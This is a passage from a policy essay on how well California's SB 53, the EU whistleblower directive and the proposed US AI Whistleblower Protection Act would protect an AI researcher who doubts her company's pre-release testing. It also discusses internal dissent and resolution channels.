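She could still write to the Commission's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people who work with AI developers send the office secure reports, and *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the tool as part of the enforcement that began in August. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists "harmful practices" as well as suspected infringements among the things people may report. The AI Office might therefore read her report, but that wouldn't give her the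 directive's protection. The company could also easily release the model before the office gives her feedback. According to eucrim, the office tells people within 14 working days whether it can handle a case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

American federal law currently gives the researcher little protection. Sayidali and colleagues write that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal acts. New York is an exception, and LawAI notes that its law covers significant harm to even one person.

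The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which US Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would extend the federal standard to AI companies. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell a regulator, a member of Congress or their own supervisor about certain dangers from AI. LawAI considers the bill's most important feature to be that they wouldn't have to identify a broken law. The bill also sets no minimum number of casualties for a danger to qualify.

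Congress has been slow to pass the act. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of that bill and a Senate committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but those votes don't guarantee that the final law will include the amendment. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, written for a group campaigning for the act, describes both the Senate and House versions as pending. Congress might even weaken existing protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, which could affect SB 53, depending on the final wording.

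The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who "reasonably" believe what they report. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes this requirement as acting in good faith, but the bill's wording is stricter, because someone can honestly hold an unreasonable belief.

A bigger problem is that the bill covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, rather than the danger itself. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object that an employee might have to show both the danger and the inadequate response. No comparable federal law requires this, and they want Congress to delete the phrase. An employer could claim that almost any response, however cosmetic, was appropriate.

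The phrase would hurt the researcher both before and after her manager replies. When she first tells him, the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond, so on a literal reading she has no failure to report. Once he says he would be glad to see any evidence she comes across, the company can call that its response.

Even without the phrase, the employee would have to show a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, are not very worried about this requirement, because courts have interpreted the words for decades without requiring a catastrophe to happen first. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, is less confident. She points out that experts disagree widely about AI risks and can't easily predict their nature or timing, so an employee may struggle to prove that such a danger exists.

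She mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely. The researcher would probably meet that standard, because her warning could lead to more realistic tests. So would many people with weaker concerns. But a law that protects an employee's job doesn't oblige anyone to act on the employee's warning, so the bar for protection can be low even if the bars for investigating and acting are higher.

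### Comparing the three

The table compares the laws from the researcher's point of view.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Has explicitly covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025 |
| Can she report a danger that breaks no rule? | Yes, if she is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic | Only if the company's conduct defeats a rule's purpose | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
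| What must she believe or suspect? | She needs reasonable cause to believe it | A reasonable suspicion is enough | She must reasonably believe it |
| Would it protect her? | In doubt | Probably not | In doubt, even if Congress passes it |

None of the three requires proof, so an employee who thinks the law requires solid data is mistaken. The researcher's main problem is that her concern may not fit the categories, although her weak evidence makes it harder to argue that it does.

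She would have a much clearer case if her company had skipped a test that its framework promised. Any employee in California could report that. The US bill might not help, because it covers violations of federal law but not state law. Gitau and colleagues also want to change that limit.

Outside testers could have the same suspicion and may be better placed to check it. SB 53 doesn't protect them. Gitau and colleagues think the US bill wouldn't either, because testers are often contracted to an evaluation organization that the AI company doesn't pay.

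An employee who is punished after speaking up must also show that speaking up was the reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

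SB 53 makes such disputes easier for employees. They have to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision, and the company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. The US bill has a similar rule, and Gitau and colleagues would add a presumption of retaliation for 90 days after a report. However, California can fine a company only up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a frontier developer "large" under SB 53. A successful lawsuit by the employee is probably a stronger deterrent.

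### What companies promise to hear

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers internally. An employee may use it if she believes "in good faith" that her information indicates such a danger. Good faith means honesty, so this is a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must update her every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

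This gives the researcher a channel that doesn't require data, but using it carries some risk. LawAI points out that an employee could qualify for the channel through honest belief and still lack the reasonable cause she needs for protection from retaliation. If the company then identified and punished her, she would have no claim under that part of SB 53. The company might well identify her, since she has already mentioned the same suspicion to her manager.

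Companies' own published promises are mostly narrower. Even Anthropic, which shared the top speak-up score of 90%, earned it largely for a channel to report possible breaches of its safety policy. Managers may still welcome concerns that a safety policy doesn't cover.

Vague frameworks also make breaches hard to identify. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps, including pausing development. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, an employee can hardly report it for continuing development. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

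It is also often unclear who could hear a concern independently of the employee's managers. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only four mentioned anything like a dedicated risk executive. Better arrangements are evidently possible, because a company that matched its peers' best existing governance commitments would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

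### Channels that must reach a decision

Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes reporting channels for dissent, which make leaders aware of a disagreement but hardly oblige them to respond, from resolution channels, which have to settle it. She recommends a resolution channel for a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, but much of her design would also suit a company.

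Hastings-Woodhouse's main model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where employees can formally dispute a technical judgment about, for example, the safety of a power plant. A panel of three reviews the case, ideally people with relevant expertise who don't manage the employee who raised it. She would also let employees stay anonymous by sending a representative, and appeal if the panel rejects their concern. She suggests the representative because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using dissent channels, and retaliation has sometimes happened even at agencies that forbid it.

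The researcher's manager only invited her to find evidence, but a panel would have to decide whether more realistic tests were worth three weeks of two people's time. The panel couldn't review forty concerns a quarter this carefully, so a company might reserve it for technical disputes that an employee and her manager have failed to settle. The proposal sets no minimum amount of evidence for a submission. If a company added one, employees would again need results before anyone would run the test that could produce them.

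Hastings-Woodhouse also wants technical teams to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increase computing by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. Leaders should learn of a capability well before it is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Regular reports could help an employee who thinks it improper to volunteer a guess, provided the form includes a question such as "What might our tests have missed?", since a form that covers only listed capabilities would leave no place for her concern.

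Hastings-Woodhouse's boldest suggestion is to let any technical employee halt a training run if they suspect an extreme and imminent risk. The employee might then have an hour to write a justification, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power through a cord that stops the production line. Her rule lets employees act first and gather evidence afterwards, which is reasonable if a short pause does little harm. She acknowledges that someone could use the power for sabotage, and offers a rapid review of pause requests as an alternative. Neither version suits the researcher, who is worried about a release, not an emergency during training.

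Companies could also train people to speak up. Airlines have taught junior crew to be more assertive as part of crew resource management, a training program that followed fatal accidents in the 1970s. Hastings-Woodhouse credits the program with revolutionizing aviation safety, but doesn't give figures for how much more often junior crew spoke up. The training may help less with speculative concerns. A copilot who thinks the plane is too low can point to an instrument, but an AI researcher would have to be assertive about something nobody can yet see.

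### Rights that employees may not think to use

Legal protection and anonymous channels mainly help people who are afraid to speak up, and monthly updates may help those who expect to be ignored. These measures, like a manager's promise not to punish anyone, may do little for a researcher who thinks raising a worry without data is unprofessional.

The legal wording could even strengthen her belief. SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, through a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. If a company copied the law's wording, she would read about "reasonable cause to believe" and a "specific and substantial danger". These are conditions for legal protection, but she could easily mistake them for conditions for mentioning a concern at all.

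A company could test this by adding one sentence to the notice for half its teams, chosen at random: "You can tell your manager about a worry before you have any evidence for it." If those teams raised more early concerns than the others over the following year, the wording would have made a difference. The effect might well be small, since beliefs in the Portuguese survey varied with how open managers were but hardly with the wider organization's climate. A manager who regularly asks her team for half-formed doubts may encourage more early concerns than a notice from the legal department.
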